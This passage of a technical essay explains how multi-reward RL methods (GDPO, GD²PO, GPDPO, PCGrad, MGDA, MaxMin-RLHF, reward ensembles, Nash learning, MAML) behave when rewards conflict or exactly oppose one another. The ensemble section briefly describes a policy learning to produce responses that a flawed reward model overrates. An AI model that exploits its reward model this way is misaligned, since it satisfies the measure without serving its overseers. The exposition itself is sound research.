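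### Masking responses whose advantages disagree

GDPO still adds positive and negative advantages for the same response. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, try to prevent the cancellation by masking such responses, which means setting their total advantage to zero. The strict version of their filter masks any response with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on another, and treats an advantage of zero as neutral. The softer version computes

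|Σ w_i A_i| / Σ |w_i A_i|,

the share of the signal that survives the addition. It is 1 when all the advantages agree and 0 when they cancel completely, and the filter masks responses whose ratio doesn't exceed a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.8. GD²PO then multiplies each prompt's update by the fraction of responses it retained, on the grounds that a prompt with few retained responses gives less reliable evidence.

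Suppose a group of four has the reward pairs below. Each reward has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Rewards | Advantage on reward 1 | Advantage on reward 2 | GDPO total | GD²PO total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 (masked) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (masked) |

The mask removes nothing here because the totals of the two masked responses had already cancelled. Only the scaling has an effect, halving the totals of the other two responses.

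Computing a separate advantage for each reward matters when the opposing advantages differ in size. Suppose reward 1 is for a correct tool call and reward 2 is for long enough reasoning. Of four responses, one has a correct call but too little reasoning, two have enough reasoning but a wrong call, and one fails on both.

| Rewards | Advantage on reward 1 | Advantage on reward 2 | GDPO total | GD²PO total |
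|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.73 | −1 | 0.73 | 0 (masked) |
| (0, 1), twice | −0.58 | 1 | 0.42 | 0 (masked) |
| (0, 0) | −0.58 | −1 | −1.58 | −0.39 |

GDPO reinforces the only correct response more than any other. GD²PO masks that response and two others, so it only discourages the response that failed on both rewards. The softer filter masks the same three responses at a threshold of 0.5, since each has a ratio of 0.27.

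Liu, Liu and colleagues tested whether responses with more conflict are worse training data. They ranked the responses to each prompt by the ratio and trained Qwen2.5-3B on only the top half or only the bottom half. Accuracy on API-Bank, a tool-calling benchmark, was 61.8% for the half with less conflict and 60.7% for the half with more. GDPO, which used all the responses, reached 61.6%. The difference between the halves was in the expected direction but only 1.1 percentage points, so the responses with more conflict were almost as useful for training as the others.

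### Recovering comparisons from masked responses

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, argue that a response can be hard to judge against the group average and still be clearly better or worse than one particular other response. They look for Pareto dominance, where one response is at least as good as another on every reward and better on at least one. GPDPO keeps GD²PO's mask and collects every dominance pair in the group that includes at least one masked response. For each pair it adds the loss

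−log σ(β(u_w − u_l)),

where σ is the logistic function, w is the dominating response and l the dominated one. The score u is the average change in the log-probability of a response's tokens since the group was sampled, and β controls how strongly the loss reacts to it. Lowering the loss makes w more likely relative to l. Retained responses act only as fixed points of comparison, so this loss applies its push directly to the masked responses alone.

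In the first group of four, GPDPO recovers four pairs: (1, 1) over (1, 0), (1, 1) over (0, 1), (1, 0) over (0, 0), and (0, 1) over (0, 0). It leaves out (1, 1) over (0, 0) because neither response was masked. It also doesn't pair (1, 0) with (0, 1), because neither dominates the other.

These four pairs have little immediate effect. Each masked response is worse than (1, 1) and better than (0, 0), so one pair pushes its probability down and another pushes it up. Before the policy has changed, both pushes have size β/2, so they cancel. GPDPO does better on the second group, where all three masked responses dominate (0, 0) and nothing dominates them, so it pushes all three up. But it pushes the correct response no harder than the two wrong ones, whereas GDPO favoured the correct one.

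GPDPO is most useful when the rewards partly agree but their conflict hides the agreement. In the earlier essay feedback example, both raters wanted accuracy but disagreed about style. Suppose they now add or subtract a full point for style instead of half a point.

| Feedback | Blunt-preferring rater | Encouragement-preferring rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, blunt | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Accurate, encouraging | 0 | 2 | 1 |
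| Inaccurate, blunt | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Inaccurate, encouraging | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Training on the averaged reward still teaches accuracy, which both raters want. With GD²PO's strict filter, however, the policy learns nothing. Each rater's mean is 0.5, so every response is above average for one rater and below average for the other, and the filter masks all four. GPDPO recovers two pairs that favor accuracy, one between the blunt responses and one between the encouraging ones.

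Xu and colleagues also measured how stable the strict filter's decisions are. They took Qwen3-1.7B models partway through GD²PO training and sampled four responses to each of 128 prompts. They then added 60 more responses to each group and reapplied the filter to the original four. This changed 16.19% of the decisions with two rewards, for correctness and length, and 27.09% with a third reward for format. Keeping one response and replacing the other three in its group changed 9.15% of decisions with two rewards and 15.92% with three.

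The filter compares each response with a group mean, so whether a response counts as conflicting depends partly on the other responses in the group. If all four responses earn the format reward, each has a format advantage of zero. Adding a badly formatted fifth response gives the original four a positive format advantage, and any of them with a negative length advantage now counts as conflicting.

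In full 200-step training runs, 23.22% of the responses that the filter masked matched the reference tool calls exactly when there were two rewards, and 27.33% did when there were three. GD²PO's main update ignores these good answers, presumably in many cases because their reasoning was shorter than the group's average. Most masked responses (88.42% with two rewards and 86.67% with three) dominated, or were dominated by, at least one other response in their group.

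In the run with two rewards, however, the two responses in 56% of the recovered pairs had the same score for tool-call correctness, and the preferred one had longer reasoning. The preferred response was better on both rewards in only 12% of the pairs.

### Results on tool calling, helpfulness and safety

The GD²PO and GPDPO experiments both used API-Bank, with a length reward that is higher for longer reasoning, up to 512 words. The table gives the percentage of correct tool calls. The Qwen2.5 and Llama figures come from Liu, Liu and colleagues, who averaged five runs. The Qwen3 figures come from Xu and colleagues, who report one run of each method.

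| Model | Rewards | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO, strict | GD²PO, ratio | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 51.5 | 50.9 | 53.0 | 52.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 47.8 | 55.3 | 54.5 | 56.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 62.9 | 62.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 60.4 | 60.5 | 60.8 | 61.0 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 57.1 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 56.9 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 62.8 | – |
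| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 60.5 | 61.0 | 62.5 | – | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 62.5 | – | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 64.7 | – | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 64.2 | 62.3 | 63.3 | – | 65.3 |

GPDPO, the newest method, usually scores highest, but by margins that chance could explain. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with two rewards, individual runs of the same method typically differ from their average by three to six points, which is more than the gap between the methods. The benchmark has 597 questions, so GPDPO's largest lead over GD²PO, 2.5 points, is about 15 questions in a single run. GPDPO's score also ranged from 63.2% to 65.0% depending on the weight of its pairwise loss. The consistent direction of the differences across models is better evidence for GPDPO than any single comparison.

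When Xu and colleagues ordered GPDPO's pairs by total reward instead of dominance, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.8%, slightly below GD²PO's. This ablation supports ordering by dominance and suggests that extra comparisons alone don't explain GPDPO's improvement over GD²PO.

Liu, Liu and colleagues trained for helpfulness and safety on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, using one reward model to score how useful each response was and another to score how harmless it was. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison as a baseline for their method, which combines gradients instead of advantages. The table averages the two scores over three test sets, and the numbers are comparable only within a row.

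| Model | Tested by | GRPO | GDPO | GD²PO, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Liu, Liu and colleagues | 5.76 | 5.76 | 5.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Liu, Liu and colleagues | 5.43 | 5.60 | 5.70 |
| Qwen3-4B | Fang and colleagues | 5.76 | 5.80 | 5.81 |

In Fang and colleagues' test, GD²PO's gain over GDPO almost disappeared: its usefulness score was slightly lower than GDPO's, and its harmlessness score was 0.02 higher. Both teams evaluated the models with the reward models they had used in training, so the scores measure how well each method optimises those rewards, not whether people would find the answers more helpful or safer.

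### How often rewards conflict

The strict filter masks responses that have a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another, so its counts show how common these responses are. In Xu and colleagues' GD²PO runs, which generated 409,600 responses each, the filter masked 35,937 responses (about 9%) with two rewards and 58,689 (about 14%) with three.

These averages don't show how the share changed during training. Liu, Liu and colleagues plotted it over time and found that for some models, conflicts in tool calling were concentrated in the early steps and soon became rare. For others, they lasted longer or peaked later. Adding the format reward raised the early conflict rate. Conflicts probably decline because the easier rewards reach their maximum, as the length reward did in nearly all of these runs. Once every response in a group earns the same length reward, that reward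 is neutral and can't conflict with the others. Usefulness and harmlessness are harder to maximize, and conflicts between them persisted throughout training.

The measure also depends on group size. Liu, Liu and colleagues found more conflicts with eight responses per prompt than with four. If each response has a 95% chance of earning a format reward, all four responses in a group earn it 81% of the time, which makes format neutral. With 64 responses, that happens only 4% of the time. A conflict rate measured with groups of four may understate how often the rewards disagree.

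The much higher rates of opposing gradients mentioned earlier for multi-step tasks measure something different, because they compare the effects of whole batches on the policy's parameters rather than the scores of single responses.

None of these measurements showed rewards that were close to exactly opposed. In Xu and colleagues' runs, masked responses with no dominance relation to any other response in their group made up only about 1% of all responses in runs with two rewards and 2% in runs with three. For every other masked response, the rewards agreed on at least one comparison. But these rewards scored different qualities, such as correctness and length. Rewards that represent two groups of people who want opposite things could conflict far more often.

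### What happens under exact opposition

If R₂ = −R₁, then within each group the two rewards have opposite means and equal standard deviations, so each response's second advantage is the negative of its first. GDPO adds the two advantages and gets zero, and rescaling in the batch step leaves the sum at zero.

In the parity task, a group might contain one matching answer, one with the opposite parity and 14 that mix odd and even numbers. The first reward function gives them advantages of 2.83, −2.83 and 0, and the second gives −2.83, 2.83 and 0. GD²PO masks the first two answers and keeps the mixed ones, whose advantages are already zero. If the group instead contains one matching answer and 15 mixed ones, every advantage is nonzero and GD²PO masks all 16 answers.

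GPDPO has no pairs to recover when the rewards are R₁ and −R₁. To dominate another response, a response must score at least as high under both rewards and higher under at least one. Any response that scores higher under R₁ scores lower under −R₁, so no response dominates another. Without pairs, the extra loss is zero, and the policy does not change.

Separate normalisation can introduce cancellation. Suppose the second rater has the opposite preferences but uses a scale ten times as wide, so that R₂ = −10R₁. The averaged reward follows the second rater's preferences, so vanilla policy gradient would learn them. GDPO and MO-GRPO remove the difference in scale, so the two advantages cancel exactly and the policy learns nothing. This may still be fairer to the first rater, whose smaller numbers don't necessarily mean a weaker preference.

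The three methods also treat a narrow majority differently. If 51% of the weight is on R₁ and 49% on −R₁, GDPO's total is 0.02 times the advantage for R₁. When the other prompts in the batch are split in the same way, the batch step scales this total up to full size, and the policy quickly learns to favor R₁. GD²PO's strict filter masks every non-neutral response if −R₁ has any weight at all. Its softer filter compares the ratio |2α − 1| with a threshold, where α is the majority's share of the weight. With a threshold of 0.5, the policy learns to favor R₁ only if α is above 75%, and with a threshold of 0.8, only if α is above 90%. GPDPO adds nothing in any of these cases because there is still no dominance.

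Some related methods would move the policy under exact opposition because they don't treat the rewards equally. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains role-playing agents on several qualities at once, such as knowledge of a character and fidelity to its style. At each step, it gives the most weight to the reward that is furthest above its own recent trend. If R₁ is slightly above its trend, −R₁ is below its own by the same amount. The weighted sum is then a small positive multiple of R₁, which group normalisation scales up to full size. MOA would therefore train on R₁ at that step and perhaps on −R₁ at the next, depending on chance fluctuations in the average rewards.

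*GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to write mathematical proofs, is designed to stop a long but valid proof from getting a negative advantage in a group of shorter valid ones. When the share of valid proofs in a group is below a set level, the proof checker alone determines whether an advantage is positive or negative, and other rewards affect only its size. This makes sense when one reward is correctness and the other is a matter of taste. With two opposed raters, the developer would have to choose which one determines the sign, and the policy would then learn that rater's preference.

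## Projecting gradients and scoring by the worst case

The methods in the previous section combine advantages, while two older families of methods change other parts of the calculation. One computes a separate gradient for each reward function and edits the gradients before adding them. The other replaces the averaged reward with the lowest one. On the parity task, editing gradients leaves the policy unchanged. Using the lowest reward either does the same or trains the policy to give mixed answers, depending on whether the developer takes the minimum before or after averaging over responses.

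### Editing gradients before adding them

Let J₁ and J₂ be the policy's expected rewards under two reward functions, and g₁ and g₂ their gradients. If the dot product g₁·g₂ is negative, a small step along one gradient lowers the other expected reward. For this case Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". It replaces g₁ with

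g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

which removes the part of g₁ that points against g₂ and keeps the part at right angles to it. PCGrad treats g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁, and adds the two results. If the dot product is zero or positive, it changes nothing. With more than two gradients, it projects each one against the others in random order.

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri introduced in 2012, looks for a compromise directly. As Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe it, MGDA chooses weights that are at least zero and add up to one, so that the weighted sum of the gradients is as short as possible. If that shortest sum isn't zero, a small step along it improves every objective. For two gradients, the weight on g₁ is

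(g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²,

clipped to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose g₁ = (7, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Slightly increasing the second parameter raises both expected rewards, while slightly increasing the first parameter raises the first reward and lowers the second. The last two columns give the change in each expected reward per unit of learning rate, for a small step.

| Method | Update | Change in J₁ | Change in J₂ |
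|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (6, 2) | 44 | −4 |
| PCGrad | (3.84, 5.12) | 32 | 1.28 |
| MGDA | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The plain sum makes J₂ worse because g₁ is five times as long as g₂. PCGrad improves both J₁ and J₂, but it improves J₁ far more. MGDA weights g₁ by 1/8 and g₂ by 7/8, which removes the disputed parameter from the update and improves J₁ and J₂ by the same amount.

Both methods change the direction of the update only when the gradients differ in length. If the lengths are equal, MGDA returns the ordinary average, and PCGrad returns (1 − cos φ)(g₁ + g₂), where φ is the angle between the gradients, which is the plain sum with a larger step. In the essay feedback example where the raters add or subtract a full point for style, the gradients are equally long at the start and cos φ is −0.6. PCGrad's step toward accuracy is therefore 1.6 times as large as the plain sum's, and neither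 method trains the model toward either style.

### No direction suits both sides

When the two rewards are exactly opposed, g₂ = −g₁. Each gradient then points directly against the other, so PCGrad subtracts both entirely and the update is zero. MGDA weights each gradient by one half, so its update is also zero.

The update is still zero when the weights are unequal. If 99% of the weight is on R₁, the two gradients are 0.99g and −0.01g, and PCGrad reduces both to zero. MGDA puts a weight of 0.01 on the first and 0.99 on the second, so they sum to zero. A reward function with 1% of the weight can therefore block all training, whereas under vanilla policy gradient the policy eventually follows whichever reward function has more than half the weight.

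The same holds for any method that rules out steps that lower either J₁ or J₂. A small step in direction v changes J₁ in proportion to g·v and J₂ in proportion to −g·v, so any step that raises one lowers the other by the same amount.

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it on the expected rewards. When J₂ = −J₁, every policy is Pareto-optimal, including the untrained one. MGDA is therefore correct to return a zero update, because any change that raises one expected reward lowers the other. But *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a Pareto-optimal solution can still be unacceptable on an important task.

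For two convex losses with a smooth sum and a small enough step size, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the gradients directly oppose each other (cos φ = −1) and the update is zero. A second result, which does not assume convexity, has the same stopping point. Its bound on the remaining gradient is proportional to 1/(1 − c²), where c is the lowest cosine that occurs, so near-opposition can slow training. At c = −0.99, that factor is about 50.

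*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) restates the theorem as convergence to a Pareto-stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. It also notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, and that its reliance on a random projection order suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

Yu and colleagues don't expect exact opposition to matter in practice, because gradients estimated from small batches are noisy and their cosine is unlikely to be exactly −1. That depends on whether the reward functions score the same responses. In the parity task they do, so even the sampled gradients are exactly opposed. If each function scored its own batch, the update would usually not be zero, but swapping the two batches would reverse it. Both assignments are equally likely, so the policy would only drift at random.

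PCGrad has succeeded on a different kind of problem. Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients are not harmful on their own, and that averaging them should give the right solution for the average objective. They designed PCGrad for cases where the gradients conflict and also differ greatly in length, and the loss is sharply curved. In these cases, a step can improve one task less and harm another more than expected from the gradients.

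One test of PCGrad used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. With soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, PCGrad learned all of the tasks in a set of 10 and about 70% of those in a set of 50. A single policy trained without PCGrad learned fewer than half of the tasks in either set. Separate agents for each task did as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger one. Pressing a button and reaching for a point compete for the same network weights, but no task rewards the arm for doing the opposite of either.

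One obstacle to using these methods on language models is that computing a separate gradient for each reward normally requires a separate backward pass through the network. Sener and Koltun's approximation needs only one pass when all tasks share an encoder. Researchers have recently applied gradient combination to language models anyway, in Fang and colleagues' ORPG and in several 2025 methods cited in the GD²PO paper by Liu, Liu and colleagues. Liu, Liu and colleagues object that coordinating gradients is too coarse, because it leaves the cancellation within individual responses untouched. Working at a finer level helps when rewards partly conflict, but when they are exactly opposed, every response has the same conflict as the batch.

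### One reward model for two groups

Cancellation can happen before policy training starts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a developer fits a reward model to their choices, and the policy trains on that model's scores. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ as

exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))).

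Suppose half of the raters prefer y₁ with probability q and the other half with probability 1 − q. The pooled probability is one half for every pair, so the best-fitting reward model gives every response the same score.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, analyse this pooling for groups of any size. If group u makes up a share η(u) of the raters, the parameters of the pooled reward model differ from those of the group's own model by at least

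ε(1 − η(u)) / (4D),

where D limits the size of the features that the reward model uses. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences, a measure that runs from 0 for identical preferences to 1. The error is therefore largest for a small group with unusual tastes. A second theorem carries the result over to the policy: trained on the pooled model, it falls short of the group's ideal policy by an amount that also has a lower bound, and the bound rises with ε and falls with η(u).

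Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward model. The result is weaker than that name suggests, because the comparison is with a policy made for one group alone. If two groups want opposite things, no single policy can be ideal for both, however many reward models the developer fits. Chakraborty and colleagues accept that learning separate rewards isn't enough, and add a rule for choosing one policy.

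The method maximises the expected reward of the worst-off group of raters, minus a KL penalty. It first sorts raters into groups by alternately assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices and refitting each model to its assigned raters. During policy training, each iteration finds the group with the lowest expected reward, regardless of group size, and makes a PPO update for that group.

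In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. The conflict was mild because each group was indifferent to what the other cared about.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with GPT-4 in place of human raters. The table covers one of three pairs of groups. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by a group's preferences, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

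| Training | Reward model accuracy, first group | Reward model accuracy, second group | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

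The pooled reward model predicts the minority's choices worse than a coin flip even when the majority is only two to one. Chakraborty and colleagues trained their method on evenly split raters, so the 1:1 row is the fairest comparison. In that row, the gain is 1.5 points for one group and 8 for the other, measured on only 50 prompts.

The win rates also show that these preferences were far from exactly opposed. If one group always preferred the answer that the other rejected, their win rates would add up to 100%. Under MaxMin-RLHF, they add up to 117.5% for this pair and to about 111% and 113% for the other two pairs.

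On the parity task, let a be the probability of a matching answer and b that of an opposite one. The two expected rewards are a − b and b − a. The smaller of them is −|a − b|, which reaches its maximum of zero whenever a = b. The untrained policy already meets this condition, since it gives each type about 1/32 of the time. So do a policy that gives only mixed answers and one that splits evenly between matching and opposite answers. With a KL penalty, the best policy is the untrained one.

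The rule corrects a policy that starts out lopsided, which training on a flat averaged reward cannot do. Suppose the original model gives blunt feedback 80% of the time and encouragement the other 20%, and each rater gives +1 to one style and −1 to the other. The group that wants encouragement is then worst off, and training moves the policy to an even split if the KL penalty's strength is below about 1.44, even when that group is tiny.

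### Taking the lowest score for each response

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, use the minimum for a different purpose, to reduce the effect of errors in learned reward models. A policy trained on one such model for long enough learns to produce responses that the model scores too highly, so they train several reward models and combine their scores for each response. One of their formulas takes the lowest score, and another takes the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement.

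In the experiments, a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and five much smaller models were trained on its choices. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. When the ensemble's score was used to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, both formulas avoided overoptimisation, but the mean alone did not when the labels were noisy. With PPO, either formula needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

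All five models estimated the same reward, so disagreement between them was a sign of error. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) prefers the minimum to the mean for the same reason, and reduces the computation the ensemble needs by giving one shared network several output layers. That reasoning doesn't apply to people with different tastes.

In the parity task, a matching answer scores 1 under one reward function and −1 under the other, so its minimum is −1. An opposite answer also has a minimum of −1, while a mixed answer scores 0 under both. The formula that penalizes variance gives the same ranking, because the variance is 1 for matching and opposite answers and 0 for mixed ones. The scores now differ between answers, so the policy learns, but it learns to avoid both types of answer that satisfy a reward function. The untrained policy satisfies a given reward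 function about 3% of the time, and this training pushes that figure towards zero.

A large enough majority can outweigh the variance penalty. With λ = 0.5, which worked best in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests, the majority's preferred answer scores higher than a mixed one only if the majority exceeds about 71%. Scores based on the minimum reward do not depend on the weights.

If there is no neutral response, taking the minimum doesn't help. When all feedback is either blunt or encouraging, and each style earns +1 from one rater and −1 from the other, both styles have a minimum of −1, so the score is flat again and the gradient is zero.

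### When a neutral answer is the right one

A developer should sometimes prefer the neutral response. Suppose one reward measures usefulness and another measures harmlessness. Detailed instructions for making a poison earn 1 for usefulness and −1 for harmlessness, while a refusal earns 0 for both. Both responses average 0, but the refusal has the higher minimum. Preferring the refusal is sensible if a harmful answer can do damage that no amount of usefulness makes up for.

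Scoring by the worst case also makes sense when each score is a fallible check on the same thing, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments. But it becomes more cautious as judges are added. If each of eight independent judges wrongly objects to a good response 5% of the time, at least one objects 34% of the time.

This helps explain the weak results of the two pessimistic methods that GX-Chen and colleagues compared with ROSA on panels of eight judges. The first method takes the minimum score across the panel. If a panel contains both a correct and a mistaken judge, no answer satisfies both, so every response scores 0 and the model has nothing to learn from. The second subtracts the standard deviation, not the variance, from the mean score. When three of the eight judges are correct, the right answer scores 0.375 − 0.484 = −0.11, below the 0 for an answer that no judge accepts.

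For matters of taste, a neutral score often means a response is useless to everyone. Someone who wants blunt feedback and someone who wants encouragement may both be unhappy with a bland paragraph that avoids judging their essay. In the parity task, 0 lies halfway between the best and worst rewards, but a mixed answer satisfies neither reward function. Where the zero point is set matters less than whether these people would accept the neutral response instead of the one they asked for.

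### The order of averaging and taking the minimum

MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's rewards over the policy's responses and then takes the minimum. Coste and colleagues take the minimum for each response and then average. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the first order scalarised expected return (SER) and the second expected scalarised return (ESR). For a function s that turns several numbers into one, the objectives are

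SER: s(E[R₁(Y)], E[R₂(Y)]) and ESR: E[s(R₁(Y), R₂(Y))].

The order makes no difference if s is a weighted sum, but it can change which policy is best if s is a non-linear function such as the minimum or maximum. The table gives scores for four policies on the parity task, with sets of 16 responses for ROSA+Max.

| Policy | SER, minimum | ESR, minimum | ESR, maximum | ROSA+Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
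| Untrained | 0 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Always mixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always matching | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even split of matching and opposite | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1.00 |

ESR gives each response a single score that doesn't depend on the rest of the policy. It is therefore an ordinary reward, so at least one optimal policy always gives the same response. With the maximum, the policy learns to avoid mixed answers, but matching and opposite answers tie, and training then favours whichever type is already more common. GX-Chen and colleagues make the same point about one-hot rewards. A function that treats the reward functions alike must give the same score to each response they reward, so the policy has no incentive to produce all of them.

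SER can favour a random policy, but it depends only on the expected rewards. An even split and a policy that always mixes both each have expected rewards of 0 and 0, so SER gives them the same score for every choice of s. ROSA+Max can distinguish them because it scores several responses together.

SER is also harder to optimise from samples. Suppose the policy is an even split and the system estimates its expected rewards from 16 responses. The true minimum is 0, but the estimated minimum averages about −0.20, because chance usually puts one side ahead and the minimum is always the reward of the side that is behind. More responses reduce this bias but don't remove it. GX-Chen and colleagues note that unbiased gradients are generally unavailable for this reason, and that researchers have turned to more complicated algorithms, such as those that update two quantities at different speeds.

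When the reward functions aren't exact opposites, taking the minimum for each response can lead to a policy that every rater likes less than another available one. Suppose the first rater gives +1 to response A and −1 to response B, the second does the reverse, and both give −0.2 to a bland response C. The minimum is −1 for A and B and −0.2 for C, so training settles on C and each rater gets −0.2 every time. An even split between A and B would give each rater 0 on average, and maximising the smaller expected reward would choose that split. Someone who can't tolerate ever getting a −1 might still prefer C, so whether to take the minimum before or after averaging depends on whether people care about their average over many responses or about each response separately.

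### Preference games

Nash learning from human feedback replaces numerical rewards with the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. It uses this probability to set up a game between two policies, in which the policy that produces the preferred response wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can raise its chance of winning by changing alone.

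Let a share α of people prefer response a to response b, and let the two policies produce a with probabilities p and p′. The first policy then wins with probability

½ + (α − ½)(p − p′).

When α is one half, this is always one half. Every policy ties with every other, so all of them are equilibria and the game provides no direction for training. When α is 0.51, each policy does best by always producing a, so a bare majority decides the whole outcome, as it does with an averaged reward. Mixed answers don't change this result in the parity task. The people who favour R₁ prefer matching answers to mixed ones and mixed ones to opposite ones, so with 51% of the vote they win every comparison.

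A preference game can still give a definite solution in some cases where averaged rewards cancel. Suppose three equal groups rank three responses as follows: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each group gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third. Every response averages 1 point, so vanilla policy gradient gets no learning signal. But two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. As in rock, paper, scissors, any policy that favours one response loses to a policy that always gives the response that beats it. The only equilibrium is to produce all three equally often.

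## Telling the policy whose preference applies

The methods described so far train one policy that treats every user alike. A user who wants blunt feedback and one who wants encouragement may get different answers to the same prompt, but only by chance. Conditioning gives the policy a second input, a label that indicates which reward function applies. The label can be a user identifier, a stated preference, a list of reward weights or a guess based on the user's past choices. With this input, the policy's response is no longer independent of the reward function, so the derivation of reward cancellation doesn't apply.

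Take the earlier example of two responses, a and b, with exactly opposed rewards of +1 and −1. Each prompt now comes with label 1, which favours a, or label 2, which favours b, with equal probability. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of a under the two labels, the expected reward is

J = ½(2p₁ − 1) + ½(1 − 2p₂).

With a separate logit gap for each label, the gradients are p₁(1 − p₁) and −p₂(1 − p₂), or +0.25 and −0.25 at p = 0.5. The policy learns to produce a under label 1 and b under label 2, and J rises from 0 to 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, each preferred response reaches a probability of 0.99 after about 1,080 updates. This is twice as many updates as with a single unanimous reward function, because each label appears only half the time.

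If both labels share one logit gap, the same two gradients both apply to it and sum to zero. A neural network falls between these cases. Suppose the gap is c + se, where s is +1 for label 1 and −1 for label 2. At an even split, the gradient on c is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, while the gradient on e is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Training therefore changes the part of the network that depends on the label and leaves the shared part unchanged.

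A policy can also receive a label and never learn to use it. If the label affects the output through the product of two weights, so that the gap is svw, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight. If both weights start at zero, both gradients are zero and training never changes either weight.

In the parity task, a label would raise the highest possible pass rate at k = 1 from 50% to 100%, because the policy could match the prompt's parity under one label and reverse it under the other.

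### Running forwards and backwards

A standard benchmark in meta-learning, which trains systems to adapt quickly to new tasks, uses two nearly opposite reward functions. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) trained a policy to control the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. The reward is the robot's speed either forwards or backwards, with the direction chosen at random for each task. If speed in the wrong direction counts as negative, the two rewards are exact opposites.

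With MAML, the policy learns which direction applies from its rewards rather than being told. It makes 20 attempts, then takes one REINFORCE step using the rewards it received. Meta-training then adjusts the starting parameters to make the policy as good as possible after that step.

This objective has a signal even when the averaged reward is flat. Suppose J₂ = −J₁, and let g be the gradient of J₁ at the starting parameters θ. One step of size α leads to θ + αg under the first reward function and θ − αg under the second. For small steps, the average reward after adaptation is

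½[J₁(θ + αg) − J₁(θ − αg)] ≈ α‖g‖².

MAML therefore favours starting points with a large gradient, where one step changes the policy's behaviour a lot. For example, suppose the logit gap between a and b is vw and v starts at 0, so the policy starts at an even split for any w. With w = 1 and a step size of 0.1, one step towards a raises its probability only to 0.51. With w = 10, the same step raises it to 0.993, and a step under the opposite reward function lowers it to 0.007.

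The table gives the average return on the half-cheetah task. The second method adds free parameters, called a context vector, to the policy's input, and only these parameters change during adaptation.

| Method | Before adaptation | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | −50.69 | 293.19 | 313.48 | 315.65 |
| Context vector | −40.49 | −44.08 | −38.27 | −42.50 |

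If the rewards were exactly opposed, any unadapted policy would have an average return of zero. The negative starting values suggest a penalty that applies in both directions, such as one for effort.

The context vector could have encoded the direction, but the network never learned to use it that way. Finn and colleagues suspect that the optimisation was too inflexible. On an easier task, moving a point to a goal, the context vector did about as well as MAML after three steps.

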